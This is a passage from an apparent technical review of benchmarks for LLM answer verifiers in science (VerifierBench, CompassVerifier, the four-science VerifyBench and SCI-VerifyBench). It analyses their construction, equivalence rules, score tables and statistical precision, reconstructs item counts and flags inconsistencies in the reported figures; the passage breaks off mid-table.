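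Converting a Hard score into an accuracy on ordinary responses requires knowing how common contested responses are. Suppose a verifier gets 72% of contested responses right and 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95.8% if 5% of responses are contested, and 92% if 20% are. Yan and colleagues don't report what share of the 1.45 million responses split the judges.

The filter also discards every response that all five judges got wrong. This matters for science, where models may well have the same gaps in knowledge. If all five judges treat two names for one compound as different compounds, they will reject a correct answer, and the item will never reach an annotator.

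## VerifierBench: science as one category among four (August 2025)

VAR and the VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues contain some science but have no separate score for it. VerifierBench, by Liu and colleagues, does have a science score, but for a single category that covers all the sciences and some engineering. It was built alongside CompassVerifier, a series of verifiers with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two later projects also use the name VerifierBench. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write verification programs, and *AdvancedMathBench* uses the name for its proof-checking part.

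### From 1.3 million responses to 2,817

Liu and colleagues had 53 models answer questions from 16 existing datasets, which gave 1,325,293 responses. To find the ones that are hard to judge, they looked for disagreement, as Yan and colleagues did for VerifyBench-Hard:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, judged each response without writing out any reasoning. On three mathematics datasets, Math-Verify had a vote too. If all the judges agreed, the researchers dropped the response.
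2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the remaining responses step by step, using several different prompts. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into CompassVerifier's training pool. Some datasets needed another round with special prompts, such as Chinese prompts for Chinese SimpleQA.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and had DeepSeek-V3 flag unsuitable questions. People then labelled the remaining 5,000 or so responses and wrote down their reasons.
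4. Most of these responses turned out to be incorrect. The researchers removed incorrect ones that resembled each other, which left 2,817 items.

As with VerifyBench-Hard, a response that all the first judges misjudged never reached a human. In the second stage, if DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake with every prompt, the response became training data with a wrong label.

### How much of it is science

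General reasoning has 1,151 items, mathematics 900, knowledge 387 and science 379 (13.5%). BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, supplies 639 items, far more than the whole science category. (One source is named ARC, but it consists of abstract puzzles and has nothing to do with the school science questions in VAR.)

Only 51 items come from GPQA Diamond, and 172 come from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Even if all of these count as science, at least 156 science items must come from other sources, such as the physics problems in OlympiadBench. Multiple choice is the most common answer type, with 891 of the 2,817 items, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many of those are science, so it is unclear how many science items have a free-form answer.

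The small number of items also limits the precision of science scores. CompassVerifier-32B judges 91.8% of the 379 science items correctly. If the items are treated as a random sample, the standard error is √(0.918 × 0.082 / 379), or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±2.8 points. For a single science with 100 items, the margin would be ±5.4 points at the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't report scores or item counts for physics, chemistry or biology, so the actual margins for each science can't be calculated.

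### Leaving out unclear tolerances

Liu and colleagues excluded three kinds of question from the test set: proofs, open-ended problems, and numerical problems where it was unclear how close an answer had to be to count as correct. They left these to future work because judging them takes special tools or expert knowledge. They don't report how many they removed.

Leaving out approximate numbers matters most, because they are so common in science. Suppose a question asks how fast a dropped stone is moving after 3 seconds, ignoring air resistance. The answer is 29.4 m/s if gravitational acceleration is taken as 9.8 m/s², and 30 m/s if it is taken as 10. If the reference is 29.4 m/s and the question doesn't specify the acceleration, the grader has to decide whether 30 m/s, which is 2% higher, is close enough. VerifierBench excludes such items by design, so a high score on it doesn't show that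 a verifier can handle them.

Developers who train models on science questions can't avoid the problem so easily. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set that was 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology. Differences in units (351 cm/s instead of 3.51 m/s) or in the precision of a constant could change an answer's reward, so the developers rewrote the questions to specify the precision, units and constants. This works for a training set, but someone running a published benchmark usually has to use the questions as they are.

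The prompts that Liu and colleagues print also differ in their tolerance. Two accept numbers that match "when rounded appropriately", while a third allows a difference of up to 1%. With a reference of 29.4 m/s, the third would accept 29.43 m/s but not 30 m/s.

### The label "invalid"

Annotators labelled 1,092 items correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid. Some items are invalid because the response is defective. In one example, a model has to calculate how quickly a droplet of molten lead loses heat, and its response stops mid-sentence. Others are invalid because the question or the reference answer is defective, such as when part of it is missing.

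Separating invalid from incorrect responses is useful in evaluation, since a model that ran out of space might have been able to solve the problem. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which uses CompassVerifier-3B to score final answers, reports that 16.12% of responses at high reasoning effort hit the length limit. Its comparison of effort levels therefore can't separate the effect of effort from that of the limit. The *CoSineVerifier* prompt has no label for invalid responses, and incomplete and repetitive responses count as incorrect.

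However, the instructions for verifiers conflict with part of the label's definition. In their prompt for general LLMs, Liu and colleagues wrote that the reference answer is always correct and the question "perfectly valid", and that the model must never question either. A model that follows this prompt can't mark an item invalid because of a faulty question or reference. The researchers don't report how many of the 199 items have such faults.

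The main results count invalid items as incorrect, so a verifier only has to reject them. When verifiers had to use all three labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on science was 71.1%, compared with 83.2% in the main results. CompassVerifier-32B's accuracy hardly changed (91.3% and 91.8%). Liu and colleagues found that general models often overlook repetition and truncation.

### Rules for difficult cases

From the annotators' reasons, Liu and colleagues compiled 35 patterns that cause verifiers to make mistakes, each with the right verdict. These five show how much the verdict can depend on the question and on the kind of answer:

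- **Simplification.** If the question asks for simplest form, the verifier must reject an equivalent formula that isn't fully simplified. Suppose the task is to simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and the reference is x + 1. A response that just repeats the fraction is wrong, but a program that only tests algebraic equality would accept it.
- **Units.** If two quantities agree after unit conversion, the response is correct, as with 180 minutes and 3 hours.
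- **Signs.** If the question asks how much something decreased, −5 and 5 can both be correct, because some people write a decrease with a minus sign.
- **Rounding.** If the response has more decimal places than the reference but rounds to a different number, it is incorrect. With a reference of 2.35, the answer 2.344 is wrong because it rounds to 2.34. The two differ by less than 0.3%, so the prompt with the 1% tolerance would lead to the opposite verdict.
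- **Option text.** If the response picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question but follows it with unrelated option text, it is incorrect.

The simplification rule applies only when the question asks for a simplified answer. One VerifierBench item defines f(x) = √x and g(x) = x², and asks the model to "find" f(g(f(g(f(8))))). The reference is 2√2 and the response is √8, which the annotators labelled correct. If the question had used the word "simplify", the same response would have been wrong. This dependence on wording seems to be rare in VAR.

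Liu and colleagues don't report how many items fit each pattern, so VerifierBench has no separate score for unit conversion or simplification. None of the 35 patterns covers alternative names for a compound or different ways of writing a molecule.

### Results by category

Each cell shows accuracy followed by F1, in percent. The average gives the four categories equal weight.

| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | xVerify-8B-I | CompassVerifier-7B | CompassVerifier-32B |
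|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.9 / 34.9 | 66.6 / 42.0 | 64.3 / 42.6 | 79.4 / 74.8 | 84.1 / 80.8 |
| General reasoning | 78.7 / 68.2 | 85.4 / 79.5 | 84.3 / 78.9 | 89.9 / 87.7 | 92.1 / 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 79.8 / 78.3 | 84.0 / 82.9 | 86.1 / 85.1 | 92.8 / 92.6 | 95.1 / 94.8 |
| Science | 83.2 / 54.9 | 88.4 / 75.0 | 88.7 / 74.9 | 87.9 / 78.5 | 91.8 / 84.7 |
| Average | 76.4 / 59.1 | 81.1 / 69.8 | 80.8 / 70.4 | 87.5 / 83.4 | 90.8 / 87.7 |

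On science, xVerify-8B-I, GPT-4.1 and CompassVerifier-7B are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, a difference of about three items. CompassVerifier-7B has the highest F1 of the three.

On science, GPT-4o has an accuracy of 83.2% but an F1 of only 54.9. By the formula used above for VAR, it correctly accepted 0.549 × 0.168 / (2 × 0.451), or 10.2%, of the science items. CompassVerifier-32B correctly accepted 22.7%, so at least that share of the responses must be correct. The upper limit is 27.0%, which is GPT-4o's 10.2% plus its 16.8% error rate. GPT-4o therefore accepted only about 38% to 45% of the correct science answers. Its accuracy is still high because most responses are wrong, so even a verifier that rejected everything would score between 73% and 77%.

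At least 70% of GPT-4o's errors on science were rejections of correct answers. This is surprising because Liu and colleagues suspected that LLM judges were too lenient. Their suspicion came from the disputed responses, most of which turned out to be wrong. The prompt may have contributed to these rejections, since it asked general models for a verdict without step-by-step reasoning.

CompassVerifier-32B scores 95.1% on knowledge but only 84.1% on mathematics. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to weaknesses in checking logical steps, but the prompt tells verifiers to ignore the reasoning and compare only final answers. The results by answer type suggest a simpler explanation:

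| Answer type | Items | GPT-4o | xVerify-8B-I | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 80.0 / 81.9 | 92.6 / 94.0 | 96.2 / 97.0 |
| Sequence | 468 | 86.8 / 35.4 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 93.2 / 74.6 |
| Number | 434 | 63.6 / 29.5 | 65.2 / 36.3 | 80.9 / 74.7 |
| Short text | 354 | 79.7 / 54.4 | 65.3 / 28.1 | 88.4 / 79.8 |
| Formula | 343 | 67.2 / 11.0 | 66.6 / 24.8 | 79.9 / 71.4 |
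| Several sub-questions | 281 | 63.7 / 37.0 | 73.0 / 51.3 | 93.6 / 89.2 |
| Yes/no or true/false | 46 | 65.2 / 63.6 | 71.7 / 71.1 | 95.7 / 95.8 |

CompassVerifier-32B is least accurate on formulas and numbers, which are presumably most common in mathematics. GPT-4o's F1 of 11.0 on formulas means that it correctly accepted only about 7 formula answers. At least 90 must be correct, because Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly accepted about 93. Many physics answers are also formulas, so a verifier with this weakness would probably reject many correct physics answers.

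General models have improved since then. Zhao and colleagues report 90.77% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 93.01% for Zheng and colleagues' SCI-Verifier-8B, and 93.11% for their own AutoVerifier. The margin of error on the full benchmark is about ±1 point, so the top two are too close to rank. Math-Verify scores 59.92%, slightly less than the 61.2% a verifier would get by rejecting every answer. The comparison has no separate scores for science.

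### Training CompassVerifier

The CompassVerifier models are Qwen2.5 models that Liu and colleagues trained further on 96,832 examples. Of these, 54,420 came from the pool of responses on which DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed. Another 24,294 are synthetic examples based on the error patterns. The remaining 18,118 come from "complex formula augmentation", which is meant to stop the verifier from rejecting correct formulas that look different from the reference:

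1. The researchers convert the reference answer to a standard form.
2. DeepSeek-V3 writes one to three equivalent versions, for example by rearranging the symbols, removing a root from a denominator, or changing a fraction to a decimal.
3. A symbolic algebra program checks that each version is equivalent, and experts review some of them.

| Training data for CompassVerifier-7B | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
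|---|---|---|
| Base examples only | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| With formula augmentation | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| With error-pattern examples | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| With both | 87.5 | 83.4 |

Formula augmentation alone therefore added 2.7 points of accuracy and 3.0 points of F1. These are averages for the whole benchmark, and Liu and colleagues don't report the gain on formulas or on science. The added examples span 14 scientific and engineering disciplines, but the variations are mathematical, so they teach the verifier that 1/2 equals 0.5 but not that two names refer to the same compound. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether 18,118 additional examples of another kind would have helped as much.

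CompassVerifier has an advantage on VerifierBench because its training examples come from the same datasets, and some of them teach the error patterns that Liu and colleagues found while labelling the benchmark. They made sure that the training and test sets don't overlap, but they don't say whether a question in the test set could appear in training with another model's response. In the conference version of their paper, they list limited testing on unfamiliar data as a weakness.

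CompassVerifier did well as a source of training rewards, though only in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 82.2% on MATH-500 after training with CompassVerifier-7B, 81.6% with the general model Qwen2.5-32B, and 63.1% with Math-Verify. The researchers removed training problems with whole-number answers to make verification harder, which probably widened CompassVerifier's lead over Math-Verify.

CompassVerifier's results on other benchmarks are less impressive. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that it agreed with human labels on less than 90% of the 168 items in Principia VerifyBench, mainly because it rejected correct answers. Qwen3-4B, a small general model not specially trained as a verifier, agreed on 92.26%. The difference could be partly chance with so few items, but it suggests that formula augmentation did not eliminate false rejections. On SCI-VerifyBench, which includes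 scientific forms of equivalence, CompassVerifier-32B scores 86.24%.

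## The four-science VerifyBench: mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology (July 2025)

The VerifyBench by Li and colleagues has separate scores for mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, whereas VerifierBench has one score for all the sciences together. The separate scores can show whether a verifier that does well in one subject also does well in another. The researchers tested 15 existing models, including four xVerify models, and didn't train a verifier of their own.

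Li and colleagues posted the benchmark on 14 July 2025 and presented it at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in January 2026. The July version of the paper lists 4,000 questions, 1,000 per subject. The conference version lists 3,989, still about 1,000 per subject, and has the same results. Two features of those results affect how to read the scores: they are consistent with only about 249 biology items, and they imply that nearly nine in ten physics responses are correct.

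### Questions, responses and labels

Subject experts chose questions at the level of university courses or of national and international competitions. They looked for problems that take several steps and allow answers in many forms. Reviewers who had or were studying for a master's degree or PhD then checked for questions that were ambiguous, too simple or irrelevant.

QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, answered every question once and put its final answer in a box. Its responses average 4,553 tokens (words or pieces of words) and often include backtracking and intermediate results, which make the final answer harder to find. VAR used responses from 19 models and VerifierBench from 53. Because VerifyBench's responses all come from one model, a verifier that judges them accurately may have trouble with another model's.

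Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels. Two annotators then cross-checked 200 questions from each subject. If a response works out the right result but gives a different final answer, it counts as wrong.

### What counts as equivalent

The annotators followed different rules for each science:

- **Mathematics and physics:** They paid attention to units, notation and alternative solution paths. In physics, the dimensions have to be consistent and valid conversions count, so 180 minutes matches 3 hours.
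- **Chemistry:** A name matches the formula for the same substance, as with sodium chloride and NaCl. Common names are as good as the systematic names of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), so acetone matches propan-2-one. Reaction equations may differ in format.
- **Biology:** Technical, everyday and Latin terms all count if they are biologically accurate, so "kneecap" matches "patella".

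These rules are much closer to how a scientist would mark an exam than VAR's "strict string matching" for names, but some could cause errors if annotators took them literally. One treats "a" and "A" as the same answer, but in genetics these letters often stand for two different versions of a gene, and in chemistry Co is cobalt while CO is carbon monoxide. Another treats chemical "states" as equivalent, without explaining what that means. If it means ignoring whether water is liquid or vapor, it would be wrong for some questions about heat.

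The paper's opening figure shows how easily people can make such mistakes too. In it, Li and colleagues list four pairs of expressions, apparently all as examples of equivalence. Three pairs are equivalent: 1.6 × 10⁶ and 16 × 10⁵, sodium chloride and NaCl, and two ways of writing the hydrogen oxalate ion. The fourth pair, y = 2x + 1 and x = y/2 − 1, is not equivalent, because solving the first equation for x gives x = y/2 − 1/2.

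The rules cover only how to mark an alternative form when one appears. Unlike SCI-VerifyBench, which came later, VerifyBench didn't rewrite answers to produce such forms. An item therefore tests whether a verifier can match acetone with propan-2-one only if QwQ-32B happened to use one name and the reference used the other. The published results don't show how often that happened, and they aren't broken down by answer type.

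Zheng and colleagues compare SCI-VerifyBench with earlier work in a table that includes VerifierBench and the two sets by Yan and colleagues, but not the four-science VerifyBench. This omission makes SCI-VerifyBench's coverage of the four subjects look newer than it was.

### Four test settings

Li and colleagues gave the verifier the question, the reference answer, and either the whole response or only its boxed answer. They limited the verifier's output to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens, which made four combinations.

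The 8-token limit leaves room for a verdict but no reasoning. Eight of the 15 models write out their reasoning first, so they returned no valid verdicts under this limit. One of the charts shows their scores as 0.0 because the verdicts were missing, not because they were all wrong.

The longer limit made little difference for the xVerify models, which answer directly. Given the whole response, xVerify-9B-C judged 90.96% of items correctly under the short limit and 90.86% under the long one. Whether the models got the whole response or only the boxed answer mattered more. xVerify-8B-I accepted 55.8% of the correct mathematics responses when given the whole response but 47.8% when given only the boxed answer, perhaps because some boxed answers use symbols defined elsewhere in the response.

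Giving the verifier the whole response did not help every model. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, another trained verifier, accepted 93.98% of all correct responses when given the boxed answer and 86.36% when given the whole response (both with the long limit), so more context can evidently also make a verifier worse at recognizing correct responses.

All the models used xVerify's prompt, which may give the xVerify models an advantage. The prompt contains no instructions about unit conversions or alternative names, so the verifiers had no guidance on which of these the annotators would accept.

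### Results by science

These results are for the whole response and the long output limit. Each cell shows accuracy followed by recall, in percent.

| Subject | xVerify-8B-I | xVerify-9B-C | general-verify | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.58 / 55.80 | 82.78 / 64.92 | 68.77 / 88.12 | 77.88 / 47.51 | 85.39 / 80.11 | 74.67 / 70.72 |
| Chemistry | 96.28 / 96.50 | 96.18 / 96.50 | 75.13 / 88.63 | 89.45 / 93.59 | 92.61 / 95.92 | 83.82 / 93.00 |
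| Biology | 89.16 / 91.07 | 89.96 / 92.86 | 73.09 / 85.71 | 54.62 / 29.46 | 84.34 / 92.86 | 83.40 / 91.96 |
| Physics | 92.58 / 92.69 | 93.98 / 94.86 | 94.32 / 97.72 | 86.66 / 86.64 | 96.99 / 98.52 | 95.89 / 97.15 |
| Overall | 90.06 / 85.47 | 90.86 / 88.66 | 79.01 / 93.03 | 82.35 / 75.90 | 91.11 / 93.68 | 84.69 / 90.31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are more accurate, while general models accept a wider range of correct answers. The accuracy claim holds for xVerify but not for the other two trained verifiers, general-verify and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which have lower overall accuracy than most of the general models. Qwen3-14B, a general model, has the highest overall accuracy in the table, but only by a quarter of a percentage point over xVerify-9B-C. It also beats the larger Qwen3-32B in every subject.

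The low recall of the xVerify models occurs mostly in mathematics. In chemistry they accept at least 94% of the correct responses, matching or nearly matching the best general models.

xVerify does best in chemistry, even though VAR contains hardly any free-form chemistry. This may be because the chemistry answers are mostly simple numbers or names that match the reference closely, while the mathematics answers are more often long expressions, but we can't check this without scores by answer type. The 96% score is good evidence that xVerify can mark QwQ-32B's answers to these chemistry questions, but xVerify could have reached it without recognizing many alternative names.

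### Counting the items from the scores

The published percentages suggest that the researchers scored 249 items in biology. The biology accuracies include 89.16%, 89.56% and 89.96%, which correspond to 222, 223 and 224 correct verdicts out of 249. These scores are 0.40 percentage points apart, which is about what one item in 249 is worth, whereas one item in 1,000 would be worth 0.1 points. In the two tables of whole-response results, one for each output limit, 20 of the 22 biology accuracies correspond to a whole number of items out of 249.

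The same method gives the number of items in the other subjects, and the recall figures give the number of correct responses:

| Subject | Items scored | Correct responses | Share correct | Accuracy from always giving the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 999 | 362 | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Chemistry | 995 | 343 | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Biology | 249 | 112 | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Physics | 997 | 876 | 87.9% | 87.9% |
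| Total | 3,240 | 1,693 | 52.3% | 52.3% |

These counts are inferred, but the evidence for them is strong. They match all 88 recall figures for individual subjects in the two tables, and 73 of the 88 accuracies, to the second decimal place. The other 15 accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of items, possibly because the researchers left out missing verdicts.

The overall scores provide another check. Qwen2.5-7B's four accuracies in the table above average 77.15%, and its overall accuracy should be close to that if the subjects were about equal in size. The published figure is 82.35%, which is exactly what the counts above give. Biology is the model's worst subject, and it has little weight because there are so few biology items. (One overall score doesn't fit. Qwen2.5-32B has 81.20% under the long limit, but its scores by subject imply about 85.3%.)

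The reason biology is so small is less clear. Subtracting the other three counts from the published total of 3,989 leaves 998 biology questions, and 249 is almost exactly a quarter of that. Li and colleagues may have collected 998 biology questions and scored only a quarter of them. The conference paper doesn't link to the data, so readers can't use it to count the questions.

The biology scores are less precise than they appear. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.7 percentage points with biology's 249 items, compared with ±1.9 with 998 items. The four xVerify models range from 87.15% to 89.96% in biology, a difference of seven items.

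The counts also conflict with the published share of correct responses, which is 45%, compared with about 52% among the scored items. The 749 unscored biology items could explain the difference only if about 102 of them (14%) were correct, but 45.0% of the scored biology items were. The published figure may be biology's share, reported for the whole benchmark by mistake.

### One accuracy, two kinds of error

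Li and colleagues describe the labels in their conference slides as balanced, "avoiding trivial majority-class bias". This is roughly true of the benchmark as a whole, but only because physics has many correct responses and the other subjects have more incorrect ones. The counts make it possible to see what xVerify-8B-I gets wrong in each subject, again with the whole response and the long limit:

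| Subject | Correct responses rejected | Incorrect responses accepted | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 160 of 362 | 24 of 637 | 96.2% | 81.58% |
| Chemistry | 12 of 343 | 25 of 652 | 96.2% | 96.28% |
| Biology | 10 of 112 | 17 of 137 | 87.6% | 89.16% |
| Physics | 64 of 876 | 10 of 121 | 91.7% | 92.58% |

In mathematics, xVerify-8B-I accepts 202 correct responses and rejects 613 incorrect ones, so 815 of its 999 verdicts are correct (81.58%). However, it rejects 44% of the correct responses. If a developer used it to give rewards on these questions, those solutions would receive no reward. Its accuracy is still above 80% because nearly two thirds of the responses are wrong and it rejects almost all of those.

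The slides include an example of this kind of error from a probability question, where a verifier rejected a fraction equivalent to the reference because the two looked different. In another example, a verifier rejected a correct response to a physics question about a particle whose constant acceleration has two components. The answer was an expression with several variables, and the verifier had to find it in a long response, handle small LaTeX errors and recognize an equivalent formula.

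Li and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of verifier, with a general model accepting anything plausible and a trained verifier then filtering out mistakes. This should reduce false positives, but it can't fix the low recall in mathematics, because a correct response has to pass both stages. If xVerify-8B-I is the second stage, the pair can accept at most 55.8% of correct mathematics responses. Running the strict verifier first and rechecking only its rejections, as Huang and colleagues did, can raise recall.

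In physics, by contrast, most responses are correct, so a program that accepted every response without reading it would score 87.9%, more than Qwen2.5-7B's 86.66%. With so few incorrect responses, accuracy depends mainly on how many correct ones a verifier accepts. The general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and xVerify-3B-Ia have almost the same accuracy, 91.78% and 91.88%, but the DeepSeek model accepts 56 of the 121 incorrect responses and the xVerify model only 13. The DeepSeek model would therefore be a poor choice for a training run in which most attempts are wrong.

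The high share of correct responses in physics also makes the annotators' agreement harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 to 0.92 but don't specify the statistic. If it is the share of items on which two people agreed, it is less impressive in physics than it looks, because two people who each labelled a random 87.9% of the responses correct would agree about 79% of the time (0.879² + 0.121²). If the statistic already corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, 0.88 is very good.

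### Recall figures that don't add up

The recall figures of xVerify-0.5B-I and xVerify-9B-C appear to be swapped in one of the two tables. Under the short limit, xVerify-0.5B-I has recalls of 64.92% in mathematics, 96.50% in chemistry, 92.86% in biology and 94.86% in physics. Under the long limit, xVerify-9B-C has these four figures, and xVerify-0.5B-I has the four that xVerify-9B-C had under the short limit. The overall recalls are swapped too. The other two xVerify models have the same recalls in both tables.

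The mistake is probably in the short-limit table. There, xVerify-9B-C has an accuracy of 93.78% in physics, or 62 errors in 997 items. But its recall of 92.81% would mean that it rejected 63 correct responses, one more than its total errors. With the other recall, 94.86%, it would have rejected 45 correct responses and accepted 17 incorrect ones, which is possible. This argument depends on a difference of one item and on the reconstructed counts, so it isn't conclusive. The conference version has the same figures.

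A second irregularity matters more for the paper's conclusions. In all four subjects, Qwen2.5-32B makes about the same number of errors under both limits, but the two kinds of error seem to trade places:

| Subject | Short limit: correct rejected | Short limit: incorrect accepted | Long limit: correct rejected | Long limit: incorrect accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86 | 104 | 104 | 85 |
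| Chemistry | 131 | 12 | 12 | about 134 |
| Biology | 37 | 59 | 58 | 36 |
| Physics | 24 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

The chemistry figures are the most striking. If they are right, raising the output limit made a very strict verifier very lenient without changing its accuracy much. That is hard to believe, because Li and colleagues say the model gives its verdict directly under either limit. It seems more likely that someone swapped false positives and false negatives when calculating one set of recalls.

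Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern in mathematics and physics, but not in the other two subjects. In mathematics it rejects 29 correct responses and accepts 189 incorrect ones under the short limit, while under the long limit it rejects 190 correct responses and accepts 31 incorrect ones. Li and colleagues cite its short-limit recall of 91.99% as an example of how inclusive general models are, but its long-limit recall is 47.51%, lower than that of any xVerify model. The published figures don't show which set of results is right, so the Qwen2.5 results are weak evidence for either leniency or strictness.

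## SCI-VerifyBench: equivalent answers generated for each science (September 2025)

In the four-science VerifyBench, an alternative name for a compound appears only if a model happened to write it. Zheng and colleagues wanted more of these equivalent answers in SCI-VerifyBench, so they had language models rewrite reference answers in ways that suit each science, such as converting units or replacing a compound's name with its formula. The benchmark has 2,500 items, 500 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering, and 30% of the items are rewrites. Zheng and colleagues also trained two verifiers, SCI-Verifier-4B and SCI-Verifier-8B, and presented the work at ICLR 2026.

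The rewrites are the main advance over earlier benchmarks, but also the main reason for caution about the scores, because many different answers count as equivalent under the prompts used to generate them.

### The charge against earlier benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks cover few scientific disciplines and omit the forms of equivalence specific to each discipline. They also call multiple-choice questions pointless because checking the answers takes no special verifier.

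The charge about disciplines is fair to VAR, VerifierBench and the two sets by Yan and colleagues, but not to the VerifyBench by Li and colleagues, which covered the same four subjects two months earlier and is missing from their comparison table. The table credits SCI-VerifyBench with five domains, compared with three or four for the others, but the fifth domain isn't all science. Its sources are MMLU-Pro and the trivia set SimpleQA, and the published example asks who is president of the United States in the first season of the television series *Motherland: Fort Salem*. (MMLU-Pro is also a multiple-choice collection, which sits oddly with the objection to multiple choice.)

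The criticism about equivalent forms is better supported. Of the earlier benchmarks, only VAR contains deliberate rewrites, and only for math. SCI-VerifyBench was the first of the five to generate them for physics, chemistry and biology.

### How the researchers built it

1. They collected more than 15,000 questions with reference answers, and eight models wrote over 100,000 responses. Five of the eight are Qwen models.
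2. In each domain they picked 500 questions whose answers can take several forms, and had models write five equivalent answers to each. Five models checked the results. If several of them agreed that a rewrite was clearly invalid, the researchers discarded it and generated another.
3. Five models judged the responses and rewrites against the references. The researchers kept only those on which the models disagreed.
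4. At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher labelled each of the most disputed cases, 5,000 in all. A third person helped when the two disagreed.
5. For each domain, the researchers selected 350 real responses and 150 rewrites. They took only items on which all the annotators agreed, and preferred those where the people disagreed with the models.

Requiring full agreement removes many doubtful labels, but the last step's preference for items where the models disagree with the label can raise the share of wrong ones, because a labelling mistake looks the same as a hard item the models got wrong. Suppose annotators label 1,000 candidates and get 30 wrong, while the models misjudge 200 of the other 970. If the models are right about the 30, they disagree with the annotators on 230 items, and 13% of those have a wrong label, compared with 3% of the full set.

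The real responses came from an unusual prompt, which told the models to put the final answer in a box but leave out the unit. If the reference is 7.16 mm, the box should contain only 7.16, and a verifier has to look for the unit elsewhere in the response. The responses average almost 3,000 tokens.

### What "chemistry" and "biology" contain

The 21 prompts for rewriting answers show what kinds of question the generated items come from. Nine are for chemistry. One of these covers converting between a compound's names and notations, and two cover matching molecules with text descriptions. The rest cover predicting a reaction's product, yield, solvent or temperature, predicting a property such as boiling point, and planning how to make a given molecule (retrosynthesis).

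Four of the five biology prompts are for computational work on proteins and RNA. Two of these are for predicting the structure of a protein or an RNA molecule, and two are for finding a sequence that folds into a given structure. The fifth prompt is for choosing a series of clinical actions, such as giving a drug and then measuring blood pressure. The biology prompts have little in common with the "kneecap" and "patella" cases in the rules of Li and colleagues.

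Mathematics and physics have three prompts each, split by the form of the answer (such as an expression or an equation), and QA has one. Zheng and colleagues report scores for each domain but not for each task, so a chemistry score of 80% could come from a verifier that handles names well and reactions badly, or the other way round.

### Scores by domain

These are some of the accuracies in percent, with the average length of the verifier's output in tokens:

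| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | QA | Total | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 84.92 | 385 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 81.16 | 110 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 76.4 | 61.0 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 73.8 | 75.64 | 4,601 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.0 | 54.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 65.6 | 70.32 | 523 |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 75.16 | 1 |
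| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 78.00 | 212 |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 86.2 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 85.40 | 485 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.28 | 491 |

Every verifier in the original comparison scored lowest on physics. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics and physics to complicated transformations such as factoring and Taylor expansions.

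SCI-Verifier-8B gets 34 more of the 2,500 items right than GPT-5 does. It gets 25 more right in mathematics, 25 more in physics and 27 more in biology, but 37 fewer in chemistry and 6 fewer in QA. The researchers write that SCI-Verifier outperforms the open models in every discipline, but in their own table six open models from other developers score higher than the 8B version in chemistry. One of the six, xVerify-8B, answers with a single token. GPT-oss-120B also scores higher than the 4B version in chemistry.

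Guessing would get about half of the items right because of how they were chosen. The researchers describe correct and incorrect responses as balanced. This is roughly consistent with a later result from Zhao and colleagues, in which a program that accepts only exact matches scores 46.68%. If every exact match is correct, at most 46.68% of the items can be incorrect, and a verifier that accepted everything would score at least 53.3%.

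### GPT-5 on the generated answers

On the generated answers alone, GPT-5 scores below 50% in both mathematics and physics, and SCI-Verifier does much better. If this test used the 150 rewrites in each domain, GPT-5 judged at most 74 of them correctly in each. It judged 413 of all 500 mathematics items correctly, so it must have been right on at least 339 of the 350 real responses (96.9%), and at least 76 of its 87 errors were on the rewrites. By the same calculation, it was right on at least 85.4% of the real responses in physics.

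Zheng and colleagues take GPT-5's score as a sign of a clear deficiency in handling complex equivalence. They may be right, but a score below 50% is suspicious on a yes-or-no task. If half the rewrites are labelled incorrect, GPT-5 did worse than random guessing. If most are labelled correct, it rejected many answers that the annotators accepted, and some of those rejections may have been reasonable. The researchers also preferred items that other language models had misjudged, which could have lowered the score. The published results don't separate these explanations, so the quality of the rewrites matters.

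### What the prompts offer as equivalent

Each prompt has a list of allowed transformations and, in most cases, a worked example. Many of the transformations are sound, but some produce a different answer:

| Answer to rewrite | Sound rewrites in the prompt | Unsound rewrites in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The interval [0, 1] | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | the five numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 |
| (x + 1)² | x² + 2x + 1 | 1 + 2x "for small x" |
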